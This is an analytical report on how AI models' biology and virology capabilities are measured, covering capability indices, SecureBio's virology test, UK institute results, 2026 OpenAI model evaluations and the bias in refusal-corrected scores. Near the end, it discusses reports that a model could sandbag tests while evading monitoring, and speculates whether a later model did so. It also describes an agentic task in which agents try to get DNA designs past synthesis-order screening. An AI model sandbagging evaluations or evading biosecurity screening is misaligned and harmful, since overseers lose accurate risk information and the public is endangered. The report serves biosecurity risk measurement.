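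The units are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It compares the index to an IQ test because the index is meant to measure broad ability rather than particular skills.

Suppose a biology test has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, and that successive models improve by exactly ten points each time:

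| Model ability | Expected score | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5% | – |
| 130 | 12% | 7 points |
| 140 | 27% | 15 points |
| 150 | 50% | 23 points |
| 160 | 73% | 23 points |
| 170 | 88% | 15 points |
| 180 | 95% | 7 points |

Ability rises steadily, but the scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. Someone who saw only the first three results might report a sudden acceleration in biology, and someone who saw only the last three might report that progress was running out, but both patterns come from the test. The steps in ability are realistic in size, since leading models gained roughly 13 points a year up to late 2025 (the author's conversion of Ho and colleagues' estimate to the published scale).

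The effect is stronger with a steeper slope. At a slope of 0.2, the step from 140 to 150 alone raises the expected score from 12 to 50 percent. The forum essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. Questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range of ability than questions of similar difficulty, but they give less precise measurements at each point in that range.

One can check whether a surge is real by converting each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the logistic curve. The scores in the example above become −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, a straight line. A real jump in ability would still show up as a larger step. On a multiple-choice test, one must first subtract the score expected from guessing. Near 0 or 100 percent, the conversion magnifies noise so much that it is of little use.

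### An index for biology

In June 2026, SecureBio launched a public dashboard of its test results, which cover more than three years and nine companies. The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index that SecureBio calculates with Epoch AI's method. The tests in the index range from troubleshooting wet-lab work to writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that the index rises clearly over successive generations of models.

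Some newer models nevertheless score below older ones from the same family because their developers have trained or equipped them to refuse risky biology questions, so the index probably understates how much the underlying ability has risen. Refusals affect Epoch AI's general index much less, since few models refuse to solve mathematics problems.

Comparing progress on the two indices would also require matching their scales, as Epoch AI does with its separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as you would expect of a model with an overall score of 160. A biology index scaled the same way would show directly whether performance in biology was ahead of or behind general capability.

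Any such comparison assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, their formula explained 71 percent of the variation in scores on average, close to what Ren and colleagues found with a quite different method. Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do the opposite. Because of such patterns, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, extends the method to four separate skills. Biology scores could also differ from predictions in this way, for example if a developer concentrated on science.

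The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that ten points on a capability index represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale only because the formula is built on that assumption, much as with IQ. One degree on a thermometer, by contrast, is the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. This problem doesn't affect rankings, but claims about whether models' progress in biology is speeding up or slowing down depend on the formula as well as on the models.

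### Taking out the effect of time

Hazardous-knowledge scores and general capability scores have both risen with model release date. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* followed 27 models on eight biology tests over three years and found that scores improved dramatically. Ho and colleagues found that general ability rose almost linearly over time. This shared rise inflates the correlation between the two kinds of score.

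Besides comparing models of the same age, researchers can remove the trend over time from both scores and correlate what remains. This shows whether models that are unusually capable for their release date also tend to be unusually good at biology for that date.

SecureBio's two articles give no correlation between its index and Epoch AI's, but the Shanghai results allow a rough check. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists index values and release dates from late 2025, including those for 15 of the settings that Shanghai AI Lab tested. The rank correlations below were calculated for this report from those two sources.

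| Biology test | Correlation with Epoch's index | After removing release date |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| BioLP-Bench | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| ProtocolQA | 0.79 | 0.48 |

Controlling for release date makes no difference to the correlation between WMDP score and general capability. Date predicts WMDP score poorly in this sample because Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from mid-2024, scored higher than several small models from 2025. The correlation for BioLP-Bench weakens but remains clear. For ProtocolQA, much of the correlation could be due to time, and the remainder is too weak to distinguish from chance. All of these figures are imprecise. With 15 settings, a correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9, and the real uncertainty is larger because several of the models come from the same few companies.

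Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same day in July 2024, so release date cannot explain any difference in their scores. The three models score 115.6, 125.6 and 128.1 on Epoch's index. Their scores rise in the same order on WMDP (71.6, 83.2 and 85.1 percent) and BioLP-Bench (2.3, 3.6 and 12.0 percent). Their ProtocolQA scores show no trend (46.3, 40.7 and 45.4 percent), but that test has only about a hundred questions, so differences of that size can be due to chance.

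On four other parts of LAB-Bench, the smallest Llama did best and the largest did worst. Shanghai AI Lab warns that three of the four assume a model can look things up, which the lab did not allow. The questions also offer "insufficient information" as an answer, and the larger models may have lost marks by choosing it more often when they correctly judged that they didn't know the answer.

DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 (both Claude models without reasoning) came out between February and May 2025 and are within a tenth of a point of one another on Epoch's index, at about 136. Their WMDP scores are also close, at 84.4, 86.3 and 83.0 percent. But they found the mistake in 11.4, 28.0 and 44.6 percent of the BioLP-Bench protocols, and with 800 cases those gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Their index value would have been enough to guess their WMDP scores to within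 a couple of points, but not their BioLP-Bench scores.

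## The Virology Capabilities Test and other comparisons with experts

Ranking models against one another doesn't show how they compare with trained biologists. WMDP doesn't show this well either, because its expert baseline is weak. In April 2025, SecureBio and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of practical problems and has a more careful expert baseline. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in their model documentation or risk frameworks.

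### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether a model could help when an experiment fails. A young virologist typically gets this help by showing a colleague the pictures and lab notes and asking what to try next. Each question describes a lab situation, and the test-taker must identify the cause of a problem or choose the next step. Most questions include a picture. The questions cover methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods, all used daily in legitimate research. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

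According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own lab experience. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Other virologists then reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew who the other was. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts who could search the web, and removed any that the non-experts could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

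A question can ask for the one correct option, every correct statement in a list, or a written answer graded against a rubric. SecureBio recommends asking for every correct statement, and Epoch AI notes that SecureBio tested its virologists that way too.

### Why specialists average 22 percent

An answer earns credit only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists five statements, and a virologist has the same independent chance p of judging each one correctly. The chance of getting the whole question right is then p⁵. A virologist who judges 74 percent of statements correctly would score only 22 percent, and one who judges 90 percent correctly would score 59 percent. Tossing a coin for each statement would score 3 percent. The real questions are less regular than this, but a virologist can still score low on them while judging most statements correctly.

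In other respects, the comparison favored the virologists. They answered only questions in their stated specialties and could use the internet. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds that the virologists had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. They averaged 22.1 percent.

### How o3 beat 94 percent of the virologists

The best model in the 2025 results, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 percent on the whole test, about twice the virologists' average. But all-or-nothing marking exaggerates the difference. In the five-statement example, a score of 43.8 percent corresponds to judging 85 percent of the statements correctly, compared with 74 percent for the average virologist.

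The two scores are also not directly comparable, because o3 answered every question and each virologist answered only some. SecureBio therefore made a separate comparison for each virologist. It took the questions that person had answered, worked out the model's score on the same questions, and checked which of the two had done better. The model's percentile is the share of virologists it outperformed. Here is how that would work with four virologists and an invented model:

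| Virologist | Questions answered | Virologist's score | Model's score on the same questions | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15% | 40% | Model |
| B | 20 | 25% | 45% | Model |
| C | 10 | 50% | 40% | Virologist |
| D | 10 | 10% | 20% | Model |

The model outperforms three of the four, so it is in the 75th percentile. Its overall score is 23 out of 60, or 38 percent. If it got two more of C's questions right, it would reach the 100th percentile with an overall score of 42 percent. If it instead got ten more of A's and B's questions right, its overall score would rise to 55 percent but its percentile would stay the same, because percentile depends only on how many people the model outperforms, not by how much.

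Percentiles count every virologist equally, however few questions they answered, and luck matters a lot on a short set. When SecureBio later tested GPT-5.5 on a different set of very specialised questions, the only expert the model did not outperform had answered just two. Percentiles also have a ceiling. GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2026 with only 52.0 percent of the questions right, so further progress can show up only in the raw score.

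### The order of the models

The rounded scores below come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which collects results on dangerous capabilities. The other scores come from SecureBio and AI Frontiers.

| Model | Score | Virologists outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o4-mini | 37% | – |
| o1 | 35% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
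| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 28% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 67% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53% |

The order broadly follows general capability. The top four are all reasoning models, which were also the strongest models of that period at mathematics and science. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the oldest models in the table, outperformed the smallest shares of virologists. But the order follows capability less closely in the middle of the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's general index but scored lower here. That gap may be due to chance, because with 322 questions a score of about a third has a standard error of 2.6 points. GPT-4.5 came out four months after the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored nearly six points lower, which is harder to attribute to chance.

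Ranking the models by percentile gives a slightly different order from ranking them by score. o1 got fewer questions right than Gemini 2.5 Pro but outperformed more of the virologists, which can happen when the models' correct answers fall in question sets given to different virologists. Raw scores are therefore better for tracking progress, and the percentiles are a rough guide to how a model compares with experts.

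Step-by-step reasoning improved troubleshooting in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, but models first outperformed virologists without it. SecureBio found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a standard model released in February 2024, did better than the median virologist. Cai says that GPT-4o also matched the median. The test did not exist when these models were released, so models had been ahead of most virologists on this kind of question for more than a year before anyone measured it.

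### How far "expert-level" is justified

SecureBio attributes the result to the answer keys, each of which records what a few virologists agreed on. Individual virologists were worse at finding that consensus than SecureBio had expected, and leading models were surprisingly good at it, presumably because their training text contains the views of many specialists.

Pooling answers can help a lot in the five-statement example. If three virologists are each right about 74 percent of the statements and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote on each statement will be right about 83 percent of the time. The panel will then get 40 percent of the questions completely right, which is close to o3's score. On this simple model, o3 answered questions about as well as three specialists pooling their answers. This would be very valuable to someone with no specialists to ask, but much less valuable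 to a virologist with good colleagues.

A test also removes much of what virologists rely on in the lab, where they can repeat an experiment with one thing changed, look at the cells again the next day, or ask a colleague. A test question gives them only a short description and perhaps one picture. A model that outscores virologists under those conditions may still be worse than they are at getting an experiment to work.

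By the time the model gets a question, someone has also noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and taken a usable photograph, and a beginner might fail at any of these steps. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise. It argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where experienced help is needed, and that the test covers the problems where virologists think people are most likely to fail without that help. This is plausible, but only a trial with beginners could confirm it.

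After the test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their performance on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, though every one of them said they did not currently use language models in their work.

#### Shortcuts and errors

A model might also score well by using clues in the wording, without understanding the problem. People who write test questions tend to make true statements longer or more carefully qualified than false ones. SecureBio's check with non-experts removed questions that a web search could answer, but it would not necessarily catch these clues. Epoch AI points out that models scored higher when writing answers than when choosing every correct statement, which is some evidence against this explanation. If the models had depended on clues in the statements, removing the statements should have lowered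 their scores. This is not conclusive, because the two formats are also marked differently.

The second version of the test, from July 2026, has 279 questions with four to ten statements each, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Test-takers get credit for a question only if they get every statement right, so on a long list, a clue that gives away two or three statements still leaves the others to work out. Experts averaged 21.1 percent on the text-only part, so it is about as hard for them as the original.

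Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, and began to wonder how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer a reliable standard. Epoch AI adds that the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. But it disagrees with Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, which described the test as already saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. The best score was then 43.8 percent, and errors in the key could not plausibly account for more than half of the questions. Scores kept rising in 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model about 54 percent.

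#### What a high score implies about risk

Epoch AI considers the test much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it deals with practical know-how relevant to work with animal viruses. Epoch AI treats a low score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but thinks a high score leaves the risk unclear because benchmarks leave out so much of real work. Mueller and Donoughe of SecureBio also call it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk.

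AI Frontiers went much further, arguing that public models with these skills raise biological risk by orders of magnitude because only a few hundred people come from top virology programmes, while hundreds of millions could get the same skills through a chatbot. This holds only if a person with a chatbot can do what a trained virologist can. The test can't support a claim of that size, because it measured models and virologists separately and nobody in it used a model.

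AI Frontiers makes the better point that if a developer considers a model dangerous only when it scores far above the experts, then by the same standard a real virologist, who plainly has the skills to do harm, would count as safe. Expert scores are a useful reference point, but no particular danger begins at that level.

### The UK institute's comparisons

The British government runs its own tests of leading models, with private questions and different experts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents two years of results for models released between 2022 and October 2025. It gives most biology scores relative to the expert baseline, so a model listed as 50 percent above a baseline of 40 percent scored 60 percent.

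The institute's general biology test asks for written answers to more than 280 questions about designing experiments, laboratory techniques and the output of computer tools. People with PhDs or equivalent professional experience averaged 38 percent. Models scored roughly 23 percent in 2022, passed the expert average in early 2024 and reached roughly 61 percent in 2025.

On the troubleshooting questions, which are the closest to SecureBio's, the experts averaged 44 percent. A model first beat that average in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested did. The best scored about 83 percent, almost 90 percent higher than the experts. In relative terms, o3 had a similar lead over SecureBio's virologists, at 98 percent, although it answered fewer than half of its questions correctly. Relative figures depend heavily on how low the baseline is, and strict marking may lower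 it as well as hard questions.

The institute tested longer work by asking models to write laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Language models graded the protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant at least one essential component was missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then checked some in a laboratory and confirmed that they could work.

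It also found that non-experts who used leading models to write protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because these are odds and not probabilities, the success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the rate with a model would be 54 percent. The study also assessed written protocols, not whether people could recover a virus in the lab.

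The institute's evidence from physical work is less detailed. In its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model's help may explain this correlation, or determined people may both ask more questions and work harder in the laboratory. Models working alone could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they still struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

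These results support the view that models have improved at biology along with general capability, since the institute saw steep gains in software and other fields over the same years. They can't show how closely the two are linked from one model to the next, because the charts follow the best score so far and the institute did not set out to compare individual models. Another weakness is that language models grade the written answers, and the institute says that checking the quality of these graders remains a significant focus. A grader that favours long, fluent answers would give models an advantage over busy experts. SecureBio's method avoids that problem by comparing the statements selected with an answer key.

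### Where the comparisons agree and differ

In a 2025 RAND study, Sunishchal Dev and colleagues instead gave models existing tests, including WMDP, and found that leading models were near or above expert level in areas such as molecular biology, genetics and cloning. Epoch AI combined some of their results with those of other studies, and its chart shows models mostly below the expert baselines in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later. Dev also co-authored the later analysis by Ellison and colleagues of which biology questions still distinguish between models.

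All three groups found that models had caught up with specialists on written biology questions. SecureBio and the UK institute also agree closely on when models first passed their experts, in the first half of 2024 or soon after. They used different questions, experts and marking methods, so a flaw in one test is unlikely to explain the shared result.

Results on image questions differ between SecureBio's test and the UK institute's. About two-thirds of SecureBio's questions include an image, and models outperformed the median virologist on the test as a whole from early 2024. The UK institute based its image questions on problems novices meet when following a protocol, such as identifying colonies in a dish or reading an instrument. On these, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student until mid-2025, when they outperformed the experts for the first time. The experts also did better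 on these questions than on SecureBio's, averaging between 42 and 64 percent on the three sets. The results may differ because specialists can easily recognise a novice's problem by eye, while SecureBio's harder questions depend more on knowledge that a model can get from text. If so, the Virology Capabilities Test overstates how well the models of 2024 could have helped a beginner in the lab.

In April 2025, models compared less favourably with experts on tests of finding and fixing faulty protocols. AI Frontiers reported that o3, which outperformed 94 percent of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test that month, got 78 percent on ProtocolQA, just below the experts' 79 percent. On BioLP-Bench, o4-mini got 34 percent and the experts 38 percent. A few months later, Shanghai AI Lab recorded 45.1 percent for the same model on the same test, which would put it above the experts.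 Differences in prompts, settings or grading can evidently move a score by ten points or more. A model that scores a few points above an expert baseline may therefore not be ahead at all, but such differences are much less likely to explain a score twice the baseline, like o3's on the Virology Capabilities Test.

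## Successive OpenAI models on the same biology tests in 2026

Between April and November 2026, SecureBio gave largely the same tests to four of OpenAI's flagship models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested each model before release, with OpenAI's filters for hazardous biology questions switched off. These assessments avoid many of the differences in prompts and settings that make published scores hard to compare. Their results come closest to a direct check on whether biology performance rises smoothly or in jumps.

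### Four tests, four models

One of the tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, and SecureBio modelled two of the others on it. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with a few groups of viruses that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, such as western blotting, which detects a particular protein in a sample. The fourth test, World-Class Biology, has 96 questions about things that only a handful of specialists know. Models write out their answers, which are marked against lists of what an answer must and must not contain. Mueller and Donoughe describe the three newer tests as non-public, so the answers are less likely to have leaked into training text.

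| Model | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | Specialist biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 52.0% | 64.7% | 56.2% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | about 54% | – | about 60% | about 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | about 58% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about 61% | slightly above GPT-6 Astra | below GPT-6 Astra | below GPT-6 Astra |

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from tests run without Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as a coding agent. GPT-6 Astra's virology score is inferred from its successor's, which SecureBio reported as roughly three points higher. SecureBio's summary of the November results gives only the direction of change for the other three tests.

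Virology scores rose in every round, by about two, four and three points. After undoing the logistic curve, these gains are 0.08, 0.16 and 0.12, and none stands out as a jump. But progress seems to have sped up. The best virology score rose by about eight points in the year between o3 and GPT-5.5, and by another nine in the next seven months. If each question had five statements, as in the earlier example, the latest nine points would mean judging 91 percent of statements correctly instead of 88 percent.

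GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61 percent on the second version of the virology test, where clues in the wording help less, and again gained roughly three points. If such clues had caused much of the progress, that score should have been clearly lower.

The only possible jump is in specialist biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.5 had in April. But when SecureBio published the newer model's result, it put the gap at about nine points, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59 percent. The April test used a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The model may have changed before release, or SecureBio may have run the test differently. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about five points higher than an older model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 63.2 percent (±3.8 points) on the questions it answered.

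### Compared with progress in other subjects

GPT-6 Astra was clearly more capable overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported a six-point gain on its Intelligence Index, which put Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Astra also set a record on Epoch AI's index. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's score is 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

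Virology improved by about four points with the same release, which looks small beside the change in cybersecurity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on a test of long, realistic attack scenarios rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A month earlier, SecureBio had argued that biology would probably follow cybersecurity towards dangerous capability, with less warning. GPT-6 Astra widened the gap between the two, at least on these tests.

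The contrast doesn't prove that the model's underlying ability grew more slowly in virology, because the virology questions may vary more in difficulty, and the same gain in ability would then raise the score less. Converting the scores with the logistic formula doesn't correct for this, because the slope still differs between tests. Cybersecurity results were also uneven. On Irregular's shorter challenges in evading detection, the two models scored nearly the same, at 51 and 52 percent.

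GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token (a short piece of text) as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. This suggests that Astra is a larger model, in which case part of each gain over Sol may be due to size rather than better training.

Biology performance kept pace with overall capability less well from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better professional work, coding, computer use and efficiency. SecureBio found that two biology scores rose and two fell, and concluded that there was no distinct step. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reported similarly mixed results on OpenAI's own tests, with a slight decline on those for its "High" level of biological risk and a small net improvement on those for the more serious "Critical" level.

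From April to November, virology performance rose along with general capability, and faster than it had the year before. The figures are too coarse to show whether the two rose at the same rate. A single release can clearly improve a model in other fields while doing little for its performance in biology.

### Why the gains were uneven

Noise could account for much of the difference between the last two models. SecureBio averages at least ten runs of each test, which removes most of the random variation between runs; the margin of error on GPT-5.5's virology score was only 0.3 points. But repeating a test doesn't remove the effect of which questions happen to be on it. Three points on a 322-question test is about ten questions. That gap would arise if GPT-6.2 Astra got 39 questions right that GPT-6 Astra missed, and missed 29 that GPT-6 Astra got right. If the two models were equally good,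 chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

In SecureBio's chart, four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards have virology scores from about 59 to 62 percent, a spread as large as the gain over GPT-6 Astra. The specialist test is even noisier, because with 96 questions a score of 60 percent has a standard error of five points. A fall of a few points on that test is weak evidence that the model knows less biology. The nine-point rise in virology since GPT-5.5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

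Scores may also be approaching a ceiling, which errors in the answer keys probably set below 100 percent. This explanation seems most plausible for World-Class Biology, because few people are qualified to check its key. Near a ceiling, gains would shrink towards zero, and noise could then turn some of them into small losses. The explanation fits the virology results less well, because those gains have not shrunk. Even if a fifth of the virology questions were impossible to get right, GPT-6.2 Astra would still miss about a quarter of the others.

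Another possibility is that OpenAI put its training effort into other subjects. The launch announcement's emphasis on coding and office work is consistent with this, but such announcements are poor evidence of how a company trained a model. OpenAI also remains interested in biology. Eleven days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, it published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of interpreting raw laboratory results and reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress on that kind of work might barely affect scores on the four knowledge tests.

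Mowshowitz raised a more worrying explanation, that the model may have recognised OpenAI's biology tests as tests and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Some evidence supports this concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier model could underperform on tests without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. But SecureBio's results don't fit the sandbagging explanation well. A model hiding dangerous knowledge would probably do worse on virology and human pathogens, and those are the two tests on which GPT-6.2 Astra improved. It did worse on routine molecular biology and obscure specialist knowledge.

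Experts who question the models sometimes notice differences that the scores don't show. Three of SecureBio's scientists spent about 22 hours questioning versions of GPT-5.5. One of them showed the model two figures from an unpublished study, and SecureBio judged its interpretation notably more complete than that of GPT-5.4, which had the higher corrected score in specialist biology. Models with high scores can also have weaknesses that the tests don't reveal. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two pandemic experts whom OpenAI invited to question GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and who found that it struggled to combine known biological concepts into new threats. Both findings rest on a few people's judgement, but they concern abilities that questions with fixed answers barely test.

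### Claude Opus 4 and the bias in corrected scores

The remaining explanation is refusals, which can badly distort comparisons. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5, the only models with higher refusal-corrected scores on the human pathogens test were GPT-5.4, which had refused 35 percent of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 model that had refused more than 90 percent. Opus 4 also came out ahead in molecular biology after refusing over half of that test.

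It is very unlikely that Opus 4 was better at virology than GPT-5.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 outscored every other model that SecureBio had tested. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.1, the direct successor to Opus 4, at 43 percent on that test, nine points below GPT-5.5. Opus 4 more likely scored higher because the few pathogen questions it answered were easier than the rest.

This effect can be large. Suppose a test has 30 routine questions and 70 harder, more hazardous ones. An older model can answer 80 percent of the routine questions and 50 percent of the hazardous ones, so it would score 59 percent if it answered everything. But it refuses all the hazardous questions and 20 of the routine ones, and gets 8 of the remaining 10 right, for a corrected score of 80 percent. A newer model answers every question and gets 90 percent of the routine ones and 60 percent of the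 hazardous ones right, for a score of 69 percent. The newer model is better at both kinds of question, but its score is 11 points lower.

One can work out how much a corrected score leaves open. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers a share c of the rest correctly, its score on the whole test would be somewhere between these limits:

lowest: c × (1 − r)

highest: c × (1 − r) + r

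The gap between the lowest and highest possible scores equals the refusal rate. A model that refuses 90 percent of a test and gets 70 percent of the rest right could have a true score anywhere from 7 to 97 percent, so readers can infer almost nothing about its ability from the result.

Moderate refusal rates also affect comparisons between models. In specialist biology, GPT-5.4 had a corrected score of 57.2 percent and refused about 16 percent of the questions, so its score on the full set could be anywhere from 48 to 64 percent. GPT-5.5 had a corrected score of 53.2 percent and refused 4.9 percent, which gives a range of 51 to 55 percent. If GPT-5.4 had answered only about a third of its refused questions correctly, the two models would be level. The apparent decline from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 may therefore reflect which questions GPT-5.4 refused.

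To warn readers, SecureBio fades the chart points of models that refuse more than a quarter of a test's questions, and adds a warning sign for those that refuse more than 90 percent. Comparing two models only on the questions that both answered would be fairer.

GPT-5.5's other three scores need almost no correction for refusals, because it refused only 0.1 percent of the human pathogen questions and none in virology or molecular biology. Small changes in refusals could still affect the comparison between the two Astra models. A model that refuses 5 percent of the virology questions and scores 61 percent on the rest could score anywhere from 58 to 63 percent if it answered every question, a range wider than the three-point gain.

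### Other developers' models

Other companies' models also improved on virology. TakeOverBench reports a score of 48 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, five points higher than Opus 4.1 from that August. A year later, Claude Opus 5.5 was level with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of SecureBio's chart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored every virologist before GPT-5.5 did. Similar gains at several companies suggest that virology scores are rising because language models are improving in general, not because of something peculiar to OpenAI's training.

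On the specialist biology test, GPT-5.5 beat every other developer's model but scored below three earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4. All three refused about 16 percent of the questions, so their lead over GPT-5.5 is doubtful. OpenAI's lead over other companies still suggests that developers' models have different strengths within biology, as they do in coding and image tasks.

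Developers' own published scores are less suitable for such comparisons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that the scores in the o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports came from an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test with slightly different questions. Google's report gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. SecureBio runs every model on its public dashboard with identical settings, which makes a difference of a few points easier to interpret.

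In July 2026, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* put closed models only about four months ahead of models whose weights anyone can download. At the rate virology scores rose between April and November, that lead is about five points.

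## Tests of carrying out biological work rather than answering questions

In an agentic task, a model might repeatedly write a program, run it, read the output and choose what to try next. A model that answers single questions well can still fail at this, because the task also requires keeping track of earlier steps and detecting when something has gone wrong.

*BixBench3* (2026) is a set of 20 tasks in computational biology. In each task, an agent redoes the analysis of a published study from raw data, which averages 67 gigabytes per task. Of the 138 results the tasks require, 82 are at least two steps removed from the raw data. An early error, such as a mislabeled sample, can make a result wrong even if the agent does every later step correctly.

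Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If it never corrects its mistakes, it finishes the job correctly 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). If it corrects half of them, its success rate per step rises to 97.5 percent and it finishes correctly 60 percent of the time. If it corrects nine out of ten, it finishes correctly 90 percent of the time. Checking one's own work, using software and keeping track of a long job are general skills, so improving them could raise a model's scores on agentic biology tasks even if its knowledge of biology stayed the same.

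### ABC-Bench and its experts

SecureBio's *ABC-Bench*, from mid-2026, has three tasks related to assembling a long piece of DNA from short ones. In the first, the agent designs short pieces that a manufacturer can make and that will join correctly. In the second, it tries to get such a design past the software that manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In the third, it writes a program for a laboratory robot that mixes the liquids. Software grades the results and gives partial credit.

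The experts had a PhD in biology or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. The table gives average scores, excluding refused attempts.

| | Fragment design | Screening task | Robot program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% (refused most) | refused nearly all | 93% |
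| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% (refused most) | refused all | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (refused most) | refused all | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | refused all | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |

Every agent beat the median expert on the tasks it did not refuse. On fragment design, though, almost any score would have been enough. The published averages and percentiles imply that about seven of the twelve experts scored zero or very close to it, four scored about 75 percent and one got full marks. The five higher-scoring experts did at least as well as three of the eight agents.

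Many of the experts' difficulties came from the format. The experts made mistakes in biology, such as ruling out suitable places to join the DNA, but also in programming. *ABC-Bench* acknowledges that a biologist would normally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, not by writing Python. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that agents outpaced the experts most consistently in coding. So the agents' lead partly reflects programming skill, and the scores don't show how the agents would compare with biologists using their usual tools.

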